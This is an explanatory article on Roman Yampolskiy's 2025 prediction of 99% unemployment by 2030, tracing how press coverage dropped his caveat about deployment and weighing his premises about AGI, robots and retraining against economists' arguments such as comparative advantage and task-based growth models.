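# Roman Yampolskiy's prediction of 99% unemployment by 2030

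## What Yampolskiy said and how the press reported it

In September 2025 Roman Yampolskiy, a professor of computer science at the University of Louisville, said in a podcast interview that AI and humanoid robots were leading to a world with 99% unemployment. Most reporters gave the date as 2030. Business magazines, tabloids and technology sites mostly reported the forecast as one sentence with a number and a year, but what he said in the interview was longer and less definite. Other prominent people in AI have warned of large job losses but given much lower figures. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, said in May 2025 that unemployment could reach 20%.

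Yampolskiy works on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm, and several outlets credit him with coining the term in 2010 or 2011. The Great Simplification (2026), a podcast that interviewed him a year after the forecast, introduced him as the founding director of his university's Cybersecurity Lab, with over 100 publications in AI safety, digital forensics and cybersecurity. This background is much more relevant to what machines may be able to do than to how employers and labour markets will respond, and the forecast depends on both.

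### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do the full range of human mental work about as well as people can. Superintelligence means AI that is better than all humans in all domains. Reporters did not always distinguish between the two. *AI Could Cause 99% of All Workers to Be Unemployed* (Shibu, 2025), in the business magazine Entrepreneur, described AGI as systems as capable as humans. Northeast Herald, an Indian news site, described it as systems that outperform humans at most mental tasks, which is closer to superintelligence. The jobs forecast depends only on AGI and robots good enough for manual work.

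Much of the confusion about the forecast comes from mixing up capability (what a technology could do if people used it) with deployment (employers' and customers' actual use of it).

"Unemployment" also needs careful reading, because the unemployment rate does not count everyone without a job. It is the share of the labour force that has no job, is available for work and is looking for it. People who have given up looking are outside the labour force. The employment-to-population ratio is the share of all adults who have a job.

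The two measures normally give a similar picture of the job market, but they could differ widely in the world Yampolskiy describes. Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, of whom 600 work, 30 are looking for work and 370 (students, pensioners, parents at home) do neither. Its unemployment rate is 30 out of 630, just under 5%, and its employment-to-population ratio is 60%. If 99% of the jobs disappeared, six people would still work. If the 594 who lost their jobs joined the 30 already looking, the unemployment rate would be 624 out of 630, or 99%. If only six of those jobseekers kept looking, the labour force would shrink to twelve people and the unemployment rate would be 50%. The employment-to-population ratio would be 0.6% in both cases.

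Yampolskiy seems to have meant the ordinary unemployment rate, since he compared his 99% with a "scary" 10%. But he also said that people who lose their work will have nothing to retrain for, and many of them would stop looking, so the unemployment rate would no longer count them. The employment-to-population ratio is therefore a better measure of what he described.

### The passage in the interview

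The interview appeared on Thursday 4 September 2025 on *The Diary of a CEO*, a podcast hosted by the British entrepreneur Steven Bartlett, and ran for an hour and a half. The forecast takes up about a minute of it. In Yampolskiy's order, it goes like this:

1. AGI arrives by 2027.
2. Employers then have access to almost free labour. It makes no sense to hire a person for most jobs, in the words that Shibu quotes, "if I can just get a $20 subscription or a free model".
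3. Work done on a computer goes first.
4. Humanoid robots are "maybe five years behind", so in five years machines can do the physical work too.
5. The result is a level of unemployment that nobody has seen before: 99%, not 10%.
6. The jobs left are those where the customer, for whatever reason, prefers a human. Machines can do everything else.
7. None of this means that automation will happen in practice. Technology often exists without anyone deploying it, as with video phones, which date from the 1970s but became common only with the iPhone. So "we may have a lot more time with jobs", though the capability to replace most people in most occupations may come very quickly.

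Yampolskiy makes the last of these remarks, about video phones, directly after the others, with no question from Bartlett in between, and it is part of the forecast. Until then he has been describing an outcome, a world with 99% unemployment. With this remark he changes the forecast to a statement about what will be possible, and leaves open when, or how far, employers will act on it.

Yampolskiy's comparison with video phones allows for a long delay. The iPhone went on sale in 2007, some thirty years or more after the video phones he had in mind. The same delay from 2030 would put mass unemployment in the 2060s. He did not say that AI would take that long, but he gave no other estimate. Employers would also have a stronger reason to adopt an AI worker that costs $20 a month than callers had to adopt video phones.

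The rest of the interview suggests that he was forecasting unemployment as well as technology. In *AI expert says it's 'not a question' that AI will take over*, a report for the business magazine Fortune, Burleigh (2025) quotes him telling workers that the question is "how soon before you [are] fired?" and saying that if all jobs are going, "there is no plan B". He also complained that governments have no programmes ready for 99% unemployment, which would be odd if he thought it might never come. But he plainly did not think that employers replace people as soon as they can, since he said 60% of jobs were already replaceable. The reading that fits all of this is that he expects the jobs to go, and gives a date for the machines that could do them but not for the job losses.

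### 2030 or 2032

Even the date for the machines is uncertain, because Yampolskiy gave no calendar year for the 99% in that passage. He gave 2027 for AGI and then said "five years" for the robots. Five years from the interview is September 2030. But he had just said that the robots were five years behind the software, so if AGI comes in 2027, the robots would follow in 2032.

Press reports show the same split. Northeast Herald quotes the next words as "In five years, all the physical labour can also be automated", which a listener would count from the day of the interview. Nair (2025), in *AI expert reveals the only jobs that will still exist in 2030*, a report for the British entertainment site LADbible, gives the same sentence with "(by then)" in place of "in five years". In that version, physical labour is automated once robots have caught up, with no date given. Shibu subtracted 2027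 from 2030 and wrote that the labour market would collapse "three years" after AGI. That is a sound inference from the two dates, but it doesn't allow for robots that trail AGI by five years.

The reading that ends in 2030 is more natural, and the podcast used it in the episode's title. But the difference matters, because counting from December 2026, robots would have less than four years to become able to do nearly all physical work under that reading and up to six under the later one.

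A few outlets moved the date earlier. Northeast Herald reported in its headline that 99% of jobs could disappear by 2027. That is the year Yampolskiy gives for AGI, and the article itself puts the job losses later.

### The missing list of five jobs

Bartlett's programme, The Diary Of A CEO, released the episode as *These Are The Only 5 Jobs That Will Remain In 2030* (2025). Yampolskiy never lists five jobs, or any other number of jobs, in the conversation.

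Yampolskiy describes a category of work that people would rather have a human do, even though a machine could do it. His main example is a rich client who wants a human accountant. He thinks Warren Buffett, the elderly American investor, would keep his accountant rather than switch to AI. Yampolskiy compares this with shoppers who pay extra for American handmade goods when mass-produced Chinese ones are available. He sees no practical reason for such preferences. Nair reports that he called the demand a "tiny subset" of the market and "almost a fetish".

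According to Nair, Yampolskiy introduced these examples by asking what a person could still contribute in a world of *superintelligence*, a more advanced stage than the AGI and robots on which the 99% rests. He was not listing occupations for 2030, so the examples also do not answer the question in the title. When Bartlett asked about his own job as a podcaster, Yampolskiy replied that a language model could read everything a guest had written, learn Bartlett's manner and choose better questions.

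The title was therefore more definite than the interview, and others then supplied the missing details. IBTimes UK's *He Coined the Term 'AI Safety'* lists four roles that might endure and attributes them to Yampolskiy, although the interview contains no such list. The four are makers of handmade goods, therapists and carers, people who oversee and regulate AI, and specialists who explain AI systems to businesses and help them use the systems.

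The handmade goods are close to one of his examples, but the fourth role, "AI interpreters", runs against what he said. In the interview he used prompt engineering, or writing instructions for AI systems, as an example of a new job that AI had already taken over. He said it had looked like a safe career for people who lost other work, until AI turned out to be far better than any human at writing prompts for other AIs. He is therefore unlikely to see interpreting AI as a safe job.

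The number of jobs that survive because customers insist on a human matters more than which jobs they are. If one job in a hundred survives this way, the other 99 make up Yampolskiy's 99%. He gave no calculation for the figure, and none of the outlets reported one, so it is best read as "nearly all".

### How the caveat dropped out

The programme itself seems to have made the first cut. The episode opens with a trailer of short clips, and the clip about jobs appears to join two parts of the passage and leave out the rest. Windows Central's *AI expert Roman Yampolskiy warns of 99% job loss by 2030*, which took the story from Business Insider, quotes him as saying, "In five years, we're looking at levels of unemployment we've never seen before." In the full interview, "in five years" belongs to the previous sentence, which is about what robots will be able to do. Moving the phrase turns a date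 for a capability into a date for mass unemployment. The quote also omits the video phones. A reporter who worked from the opening of the episode, or from another outlet's account of it, would have had no reason to suspect a caveat.

The Diary Of A CEO also left out any "could" when it wrote in its episode description that Yampolskiy "reveals how AI will take 99% of jobs".

Other reporters worked from the full passage and still left out the qualification. In Fortune, Burleigh accurately quotes the 99%, the remark about jobs where people prefer a human, and the words "But anything else can be fully automated." She stops just before Yampolskiy says that this "doesn't mean it will be automated in practice", which leaves readers with a wrong idea of what he concluded.

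Shibu also leaves out the caveat, although her article seems to keep part of its wording. She writes that AI will "very quickly" gain the capacity to take over other occupations. Those words match the end of the passage on deployment, where Yampolskiy contrasts how quickly AI will become capable with how slowly it may be used. Without the point about slow use, "very quickly" sounds like another reason to expect the collapse on schedule.

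Two outlets kept the caveat. Nair ends his article with the video phone example and explains that a technology's existence does not mean anyone will use it. This comes after a headline about the only jobs that will exist in 2030 and a flat statement that AI "will take 99 percent of jobs in the next five years". IBTimes UK quotes the caveat at greater length and correctly concludes that the warning "is about capability, not a fixed deadline", but it tells readers in the headline that their job has five years left.

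IBTimes UK also credits the caveat to KRON4, a San Francisco television station, as if Yampolskiy had softened his forecast in a separate conversation. More likely, KRON4 relayed his words from the podcast, since the quoted sentences match it and Nair reported their substance on the day the episode came out. Yampolskiy made the claim and qualified it in the same minute, but a reader who trusts the attribution would think he made a bold claim in September and backed away from it later.

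Press reports also changed what the 99% referred to. Yampolskiy spoke of unemployment, while Shibu wrote of 99% of workers. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, ran a headline about AI eliminating 99% of *jobs*, but opened the story by saying AI could leave 99% of *workers* jobless. These claims differ because machines could take over 99% of today's jobs without causing high unemployment if people moved into new ones. This has happened with most farm work over the past two centuries. Yampolskiy's prediction depends on his claim that it can't happen again, which the headlines about jobs leave out.

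Fortune also distorted Yampolskiy's view of free time. Its headline presents 80 hours a week of it as a consolation, and Burleigh writes that he sees an "upside" in the change. But in the passage she quotes, he asks worried questions about who will pay for people without work and what they will do with an extra 60 or 80 hours a week. In IBTimes UK he calls the free time "the hard problem", since many people find the meaning of their lives in their jobs.

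### What he has said since

*The Diary of a CEO* released the discussion of jobs again in 2026, as an excerpt. Shortform's *Most Replayed Moment* (2026), a summary of that excerpt, dates it to 22 May. The new title leaves out the five jobs and 2030, and instead refers to predictions for "the next 20 years" and the question of whether AI will "really take all jobs". The material is from the interview of the previous September, so the new title is not evidence about Yampolskiy's views. Viewers who see the 2026 date could easily mistake the clip for a new forecast.

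He did return to the timing of AGI in new interviews. On the British podcast *Triggernometry*, the host Konstantin Kisin mentioned a betting market that gave OpenAI a 52% chance of reaching AGI by 2030 (The Singju Post, 2026, transcript published 15 April). Yampolskiy called 2030 "somewhat conservative" and said it "could be a year or two". That would put AGI between the spring of 2027 and the spring of 2028, so his date had either stayed the same or moved about a year later. If robots are still five years behind, his forecast for physical work now falls in 2032 or 2033.

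He added that, according to some people, AGI already exists and its makers have not deployed it, evidently still thinking of the distinction he had drawn with video phones. In the same interview he spoke again of free labour, "cognitive and physical", and valued it at about $10 trillion a year, but he attributed the date for it, two years, to what the AI companies were telling their investors.

By September 2026 Yampolskiy was mainly arguing for a permanent ban on general superintelligence. He told Nate Hagens, host of The Great Simplification, that a pause would not be enough. He said people could get the economic benefits from narrow systems, each built for a particular problem, without creating "a replacement for humanity". He also saw some signs that the companies might slow down. Leaders of the top laboratories had suggested they were open to pausing, he said, and he believed at least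 two had halted their most advanced research for a couple of weeks.

These remarks show that the 99% forecast depends on companies building AI that can do everything people do, a condition the coverage rarely mentioned. Yampolskiy thinks they are close and hopes governments will stop them from going further. If governments did so before AGI arrived, the forecast would go untested, because AI of that kind would not exist in 2030 or 2032.

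## The argument from human-level AI to 99% unemployment

Yampolskiy's forecast rests on six premises, which he stated at different points in the interview. In logical order they are:

1. AGI arrives in about 2027.
2. It works as a drop-in employee, his term for an AI system that can take over a worker's whole job without anyone redesigning the job. It costs about as much as a software subscription.
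3. Humanoid robots match human dexterity by about 2030, so machines can do physical work too, including plumbing.
4. Employers then stop hiring people.
5. No new jobs take up the people who lost the old ones, because the same AI and robots can do the new jobs as well.
6. The only work left is work for which customers want a human.

The sixth premise mostly follows from the fourth and fifth, but the others could each fail separately. Even if each of the first five had an 80% chance of being true given that the earlier ones were true, the chance that all five were true would be only about one in three.

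### AGI by 2027

Yampolskiy took the 2027 date from prediction markets and the heads of the leading AI companies. In early 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were all predicting AGI within five years, according to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of how AI might develop. That put 2027 at the early end of their predictions. Kokotajlo and colleagues set their scenario in 2027 because they thought it the single most likely year for AGI, but their median estimate was somewhat later.

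Forecasts then moved back and forth. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. In April, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* from the AI Futures Project (2026), the group behind the scenario, moved Kokotajlo's date for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028.

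The largest change came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean AI so good that a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They define that AI as better than top experts at virtually all tasks. This is a higher bar than AGI, so their probability of AGI by the same date should be at least as high.

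Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Even in the most aggressive model by Lifland and colleagues, the chance of so large a contribution from AI by November had been less than 4%. They then extended several trends. Under one, based on how good AI is at choosing research directions, the superhuman researcher arrives in July or September 2027. Under another, based on employees' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work, it arrives in mid-2028.

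All this makes Yampolskiy's date look much more plausible than it did in February. But the new evidence comes largely from one company, and the forecasters published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors. The evidence also concerns AI research, which people do on computers and can often check by running an experiment. AI could become superhuman at that before it can run a sales team or handle a difficult tenant.

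The track record of the people Yampolskiy relied on is fairly good. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. He found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Progress the leaders expected in six months typically took six to 18 months. If a September 2025 forecast of AGI in mid-2027 slipped in the same proportion, AGI would arrive between mid-2027 and early 2031. This range seems reasonable, though it stretches Todd's rule well beyond the short forecasts it came from. The first premise is plausible, but the exact year is uncertain.

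### An employee for $20 a month

Besides performing well on each task, a drop-in employee has to take on vague assignments, notice when an assignment has changed, and deal with colleagues and customers over weeks or months. High test scores are weak evidence that an AI can do these things.

A better test is software engineering at the AI companies, since they have the best models and staff who know how to use them. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead were forecasting coding automation from how much AI speeds up these companies' engineers (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*), a measure that only makes sense while the companies still employ engineers. The milestone they were trying to date is the point at which a company would rather fire its human engineers than give up AI for coding. That is a lower bar than a drop-in employee, because a company could reach it and still want both.

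So AI did not yet work as a drop-in programmer in August 2026, even where conditions were best. If the November forecasts are right, it could in 2027 or 2028, and it might be able to do other desk jobs soon after.

Yampolskiy's argument doesn't require AI labor to cost as little as the $20 monthly subscription he cites. An agent that works all day would probably cost more, because it uses much more computing than a person who asks a chatbot a few questions, and AI companies have sold their services at a loss. The writer Martin Ford notes in *AI Is Coming for All of Our Jobs*, published by In These Times, that OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024 because computing and salaries cost much more than it earned. Even if a full-time AI worker cost 100 times as much as the subscription, that would be $24,000 a year, less than most full-time employees in the United States earn. An employer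 who could get the same work for that price would have a strong reason to switch.

### Robots that can do plumbing

Yampolskiy expects that by about 2030 robots will be able to compete with people in all physical work, and he included plumbers. Plumbing is hard for robots because every house is different and much of the work is in cramped spaces where it is difficult to see.

In early 2026 robots were far from this. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) assessed what robots could do without human control. They judged each task by the best robot available, humanoid or not.

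| Task | Best results | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picking warehouse items of different weight and fragility | Over 99% reliable, near human speed | Commercial use |
| Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | About 95% accurate, four times slower than a worker | Works in the lab |
| Inserting small objects, such as a key in a lock | Reliability often low or unclear, usually 3–5 times slower than a person | Significant limits in the lab |
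| Connecting cables inside a computer case | Nobody has attempted the whole task | Significant limits in the lab |
| Assembling IKEA furniture | A robot positions planks and a person drives the screws | Early research |

Rivière and Denain did not assess plumbing, but connecting cables inside a computer case has some of the same difficulties. They consider slowness a lesser problem, since a robot can work 20 hours a day. They think the main obstacle is transfer, the ability to handle new objects and places without much new training. Plumbing requires this ability because customers' kitchens differ, whereas a factory can arrange the work around a robot.

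The best evidence of progress on transfer came in September 2026, when the American company Figure tested its humanoid robots in 30 homes they had never entered. The robots had to tidy a living room, fold towels or make a bed, and they succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%), according to ifeng's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). Wallstreetcn's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task without a safety intervention by a person. But Figure had already trained the robots on these three chores in other places.

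Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that a version that had not first learned from Figure's large collection of data on human behaviour succeeded in only 9% of trials. Figure tested the two versions side by side, so the rise from 9% to 56% shows how much the data helped, not how fast robots are improving from year to year. Still, the third premise depends on robots learning general skills from watching people, and this result is evidence that the method works.

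Factory results are better. TrendForce's *Humanoid Robot Market Bulletin* (2026) gives a 98% success rate for a Xiaomi robot on screw-fastening tasks in a car factory. A robot that drove 1,000 screws a day at that rate would still get 20 wrong. Soft materials are harder to handle. In July, People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) described separating two pieces of fabric as a demanding test, because too much force distorts the cloth and too little fails to grip it.

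#### How many robots there are

Manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to the research firm Omdia, cited in Ngo's *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (2026). Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports that another firm, Counterpoint Research, counted more than 38,000 shipped in the first nine months of 2026.

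Most of these robots are not doing ordinary jobs. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports that more than 60% of the 22,000 robots shipped in the first half of the year went to entertainment, research or the production of training data. Manufacturing took 13% and warehouses 5%, or about 4,000 robots in total. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) puts the share in "industrial and commercial applications" at more than 70%. The two counts may differ mainly in what they classify as commercial, since a robot rented for a show could count as either entertainment or commercial use. According to the trade site HumanoidMegaHub, most of the growth in the third quarter came from theme parks, shops and public venues.

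Robots are already cheap enough to tempt employers. Sacra's *Figure 03 Brings Humanoids Home* lists NEO, a home robot from the company 1X, at $20,000 or $499 a month. The monthly price is 25 times that of Yampolskiy's subscription but much less than a monthly wage in a rich country. If such a robot could do a cleaner's whole job, hotels would want thousands of them.

Automating physical work would still require building the robots. A company can copy an AI program that does desk work almost instantly, but every robot needs motors, hands and a battery. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts that annual shipments of humanoids will grow by nearly 95% a year and exceed 510,000 by 2030. At that rate, manufacturers would ship about a million from 2026 to 2030. If each robot worked around the clock and did the work of three people, they could replace about three million workers,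 or roughly one in a thousand of the world's 3.5 billion.

IDC's forecast may be much too low, since shipments roughly quadrupled in the first half of 2026. If they reach 55,000 for the year and then quadruple every year through 2030, the total would be about 19 million robots, enough on the same assumption to replace fewer than 2% of workers. Other kinds of robot would add to this, but after decades of investment there are just over five million industrial robots, according to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026). AGI might design better robots and run the factories that make them, but it would have to expand production extraordinarily fast to make up the difference by 2030, or even by 2032.

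The third premise could therefore be true, in the sense that some robot can do a plumber's job in 2030, while almost all plumbers still have work because there are too few robots to replace them.

### Whether employers stop hiring

The weakest step in the argument is from the third premise to the fourth. The first three premises are about what AI can do, and the fourth is about its deployment. Yampolskiy links them by appealing to the low price of AI labour.

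The financial incentive to automate work is large. Ford's article for In These Times describes Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all human labour, which it values at about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. The AI companies have a further reason to push for automation because, by Ford's account, their revenue is far too low to justify what they have invested.

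Yampolskiy's own remarks suggest that the incentive alone does not produce quick results. In the same interview he said that existing models could already replace 60% of jobs but had not done so. If he was right, employers in September 2025 were passing up enormous savings. Ten months later Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, still saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*.

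One explanation is that the 60% was too high because the models could not do some of those jobs. In that case, Yampolskiy overestimated what AI could do at the time, which is a reason to doubt his dates for what it will do next. The other explanation is that the models could do the jobs but employers were slow to use them, in which case having the technology is not enough to cause mass unemployment within a year or two. Either explanation makes his five-year timeline less likely.

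A good reply is that existing models may be able to do 60% of jobs only after an employer has reorganised the work, connected the AI to the company's systems and assigned someone to check the results. A drop-in employee would, by definition, need none of that. Employers who had done little with earlier models might then replace people very quickly, so slow adoption before that point would be weak evidence about the speed afterwards. This is probably the best argument for a sudden change in desk work, but it doesn't apply to physical work, where employers would have to wait for the robots.

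However, Yampolskiy agreed in the interview that unemployment may rise gradually over 20 years. If it rose in a straight line from 5% in 2025 to 99% in 2045, it would go up by 4.7 percentage points a year and reach about 28% in 2030. That would be slightly worse than the peak of the Great Depression in the United States, but more than two-thirds of the labour force would still have jobs. A 20-year rise is compatible with his prediction of 99% unemployment within five years only if the five years are the time until the machines exist and the 20 years are the time they take to have their full effect on employment. He makes the same distinction in his remark about video phones.

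### Why retraining would not help

The most important part of Yampolskiy's argument is his reply to the usual objection that any workers who are replaced will find other work, as they did after earlier inventions. He says those inventions were tools, whereas this one is "a worker". A tractor lets one person plough more land, but somebody has to drive it and plan the planting. When tractors reduced the need for farm workers, people moved into jobs that tractors couldn't do. AGI could also do the jobs that displaced workers would move into.

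This argument doesn't require that new jobs stop appearing. Suppose that AI makes films so cheap that studios want a million people to design imaginary worlds for them. In the past, workers who had lost other jobs would have trained for this one. But if AI can design worlds equally well for the price of a subscription, the studios will use it from the first day. A person needs months or years to learn the work, while a company can make another copy of the AI in minutes. Anyone who replies that technology has always created new jobs therefore has to explain why employers would give those jobs to people.

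Yampolskiy gives examples of how he thinks this will go. Drivers tell him that nobody knows the streets as they do, he said, but driverless cars are already replacing some of them. People who could not make a living in other fields were told to learn to code, until AI began to write code. The next suggestion was prompt engineering, but AI soon became better at that too. Each new plan lasted less time than the one before, and in his view there is "no plan B" once machines can do every job.

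Tao Lin, a researcher at Anthropic, made a similar prediction in November 2026. He expected everyone to move "to a new occupation briefly" and then become unemployable (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says Pretty Much All Humans Will Become "Permanently Unemployable"*). Wilkins doubts this and points out that Lin had a financial interest in making AI sound powerful, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. That is a fair reason for caution about Lin's confidence, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong, and Yampolskiy, who made the same argument, didn't own part of the company.

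The examples support the argument less well than they seem to. Prompt engineering was a small and very new occupation. Programming is much larger, but in August 2026 forecasters were still measuring AI as a tool, by how much it helped programmers. The argument also depends on AI being able to do *every* job. If machines could do 90% of the work in an economy, people could still move into the remaining 10%, and demand for that work might grow.

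Yampolskiy's own schedule leaves time for displaced office workers to move into manual work. If AI takes over desk work in 2027 and robots need until 2030 or 2032, an accountant who loses her job would have three to five years in which she could work as a plumber. Many others would also switch to manual work, so wages would probably fall, and robots might eventually take those jobs too. But these jobs would delay 99% unemployment until robots were both good enough and numerous enough to do them.

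If AI and robots could do every job cheaply and in unlimited numbers, retraining alone would not keep most people employed. Economists who reject the conclusion mostly question whether the supply would be unlimited. If it is limited, comparative advantage can leave work for people even when machines are better at everything.

### The jobs where people want a human

The last premise determines how close unemployment comes to 99%. Yampolskiy's examples, such as the rich client who wants a human accountant, involve unusual tastes. But many people might also prefer a human nurse, teacher or judge, even if a machine did the job as well. If such preferences preserved one job in ten, unemployment would be about 90% on his other assumptions. That would be almost as great an upheaval, but ten times as many people would still have work.

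## Economists' objections and the replies to them

Economists have argued about the general claim behind Yampolskiy's forecast, that AI will leave most people without work, but none seems to have answered him by name.

Economists are much less worried about AI job losses than the people who build AI. According to Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*, the builders expect AI to eliminate many millions of jobs, while people who study labour markets do not. Of 16 leading economists the Wall Street Journal surveyed in June 2026, eight expected no net change in the number of jobs, five a net loss and three a net gain, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

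### Comparative advantage

A producer has a comparative advantage in making something if it gives up less of other goods to make it than other producers do, even if another producer is better at making everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI with a robot body can write 100 reports or cook 20 meals, while a person can write one report or cook two meals. The AI is better at both, but it gives up five reports for each meal it cooks, while a person gives up only half a report. If a company needs 20 meals, it loses 100 reports if the AI cooks them but only ten if ten people do. It should therefore let people cook and leave the reports to the AI.

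This shows that people can still do something useful when machines are better at everything, as long as machine time is limited, but the work may pay too little to live on. Two meals take the AI a tenth of an hour. If the company can rent the AI for $10 an hour, those meals cost it $1, and it won't pay a person more than that to cook them. The US federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour, so hiring the cook at $1 would be illegal, and few people could live on that pay if it were legal.

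The result depends on the price of an AI hour, which depends on how scarce AI is. Suppose reports sell for $5 each and there are too few AIs to write all the reports customers want. An AI hour is then worth $500, and a person who cooks two meals saves $50 of AI time. But if suppliers can add AI hours at a cost of $10 each, they will add more until the price of an hour falls to about $10 and the cook's pay to about $1. Comparative advantage is therefore a good objection to mass unemployment by 2030, when robots will probably still be scarce, but a much weaker objection to mass unemployment eventually.

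A wage of $1 an hour is also less bad than it sounds, because prices would fall too. Leaving out ingredients, a meal would cost 50 cents and a report 10 cents. An hour's pay would buy two meals, as many as the cook could make alone in that time, or ten reports, where the cook could write only one. But AI can't make more land, and data centres would compete with households for land and electricity, so the cook might be able to afford plenty of food but not the rent.

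Critics of the comparative advantage argument often point out that horses must have had such an advantage over engines too. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok, who had argued that AGI would not make human labour worthless, addresses this point in *What About The Horses?* (Tabarrok, 2025). Most horses lost their work anyway, and their population collapsed. They could no longer earn enough to cover their feed and stabling. People could survive a similar fall in the value of their work because they can own shares in the machines and vote for benefits, but that income would not give them jobs.

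### New demand and the lump of labour

Economists use the term "lump-of-labour fallacy" for the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so every job a machine takes is lost for good. The St. Louis Fed's *Examining the "Lump of Labor" Fallacy Using a Simple Economic Model* (2020) applies the term to fears about robots and AI, and notes that Elizabeth I refused to patent a knitting machine in 1589 because it might put knitters out of work. When machines make something cheaper, customers spend the money they save on other things, which creates jobs elsewhere.

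Machines can even increase the number of jobs in a trade they enter. The economist Michael Webb gives the example of cash machines in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Michael Webb on whether AI will soon cause job loss, lower incomes*. Each bank branch needed fewer staff once machines handed out the cash, so branches became cheaper to run. Banks then opened so many more branches that the total number of branch staff rose.

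Yampolskiy accepts that new work will appear but expects AI to do that work too, so he doesn't commit the lump-of-labour fallacy. New bank branches still needed staff because cash machines could only hand out money, whereas a bank with AGI and capable robots could open a branch without hiring anyone.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024), gives a more exact version of this reply. It divides work into very small tasks and argues that a new job only combines old tasks in a new way. Its example is prompt engineering, which Yampolskiy also uses. A prompt engineer decides what result is wanted, writes an instruction, reads the output and judges whether to try again. People did all of these things long before chatbots. An AI that could do every small task could therefore do any job made up of them, including jobs nobody has thought of yet.

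The spending argument has another weakness when the new workers are machines, because their earnings go to their owners. People who join the workforce spend their wages and so create work for others. An AI's owners may spend its earnings on human services or on more computers. A reader's comment on *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes AGI as "artificial people" from an economic point of view, but the comparison doesn't hold for spending.

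The dispute is about 200 years old. David Ricardo, the economist most closely associated with comparative advantage, first wrote that machinery would benefit everybody by lowering prices, but changed his mind when he considered the jobs it would take, according to *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a conversation with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell.

### Models of an economy with AGI

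The economists Korinek and Suh modeled mathematically what would happen if AI could do everything. They assume that every product requires many tasks, and that doing more of one task only partly makes up for doing less of another. Machines can do all tasks up to some level of complexity, and that level rises over time. At first, automation raises wages because people concentrate on the tasks machines can't do and have more machine output to work with. Eventually, too few of those tasks remain for all the workers, so some have to compete directly with machines, and everyone's wage falls to the cost of using a machine for the same work.

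That last stage begins when the share of tasks that machines can do reaches K/(K + L), where K is the amount of capital, such as machines and computers, and L is the amount of labour. With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. In Korinek and Suh's example with these numbers, wages rise until machines can do a little over 80% of tasks and then fall by about 85%. Rising wages are therefore weak evidence that a collapse is far off. More investment raises the threshold, so workers do better if companies build machines quickly but learn to automate new tasks slowly.

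Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | How much machines can do | Wages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Business as usual | About 1% of the remaining tasks each year, never all of them | Rise roughly with output, which grows by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within five years | Collapse after about three years |
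| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but never all of them | Collapse, then start to recover around year nine |

The aggressive scenario uses the same five-year timeline as Yampolskiy's forecast, but that timeline is an assumption. Korinek and Suh took it from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who estimated in 2023 that AGI was five to 20 years away. The fourth scenario is a warning that a few hard-to-automate tasks may not protect workers. Korinek writes in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) that wages may decline "even if full automation is never reached".

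A later model, in Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025), leads to a less gloomy conclusion. Restrepo assumes that AI can do all work, including physical work, given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. He distinguishes essential work, which the economy needs to keep growing (such as producing energy or food), from work that could stay at a fixed level (such as crafts or hospitality). In the model, AI eventually takes part in all of the essential work, but people may keep some of the rest.

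Restrepo also explains why comparative advantage doesn't reserve any essential work for people. If only people produced energy, for example, its supply would stay roughly fixed while AI produced more and more of everything else, and the shortage would limit the whole economy. Moving some AI into energy production would then be profitable. People could still work there, but an hour of their work would be worth only the computing power it saved, the same ceiling that held the cook's pay at $1. As computing power grows and the ceiling stays fixed, workers' share of national income falls towards zero.

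Yet Restrepo finds that total wages would be no lower than before AGI. He reasons that workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so they would not need to accept less outside it. This argument holds only if human skill and computing power are the only scarce resources. If the zone also needs land, workers have to outbid the AI companies for it.

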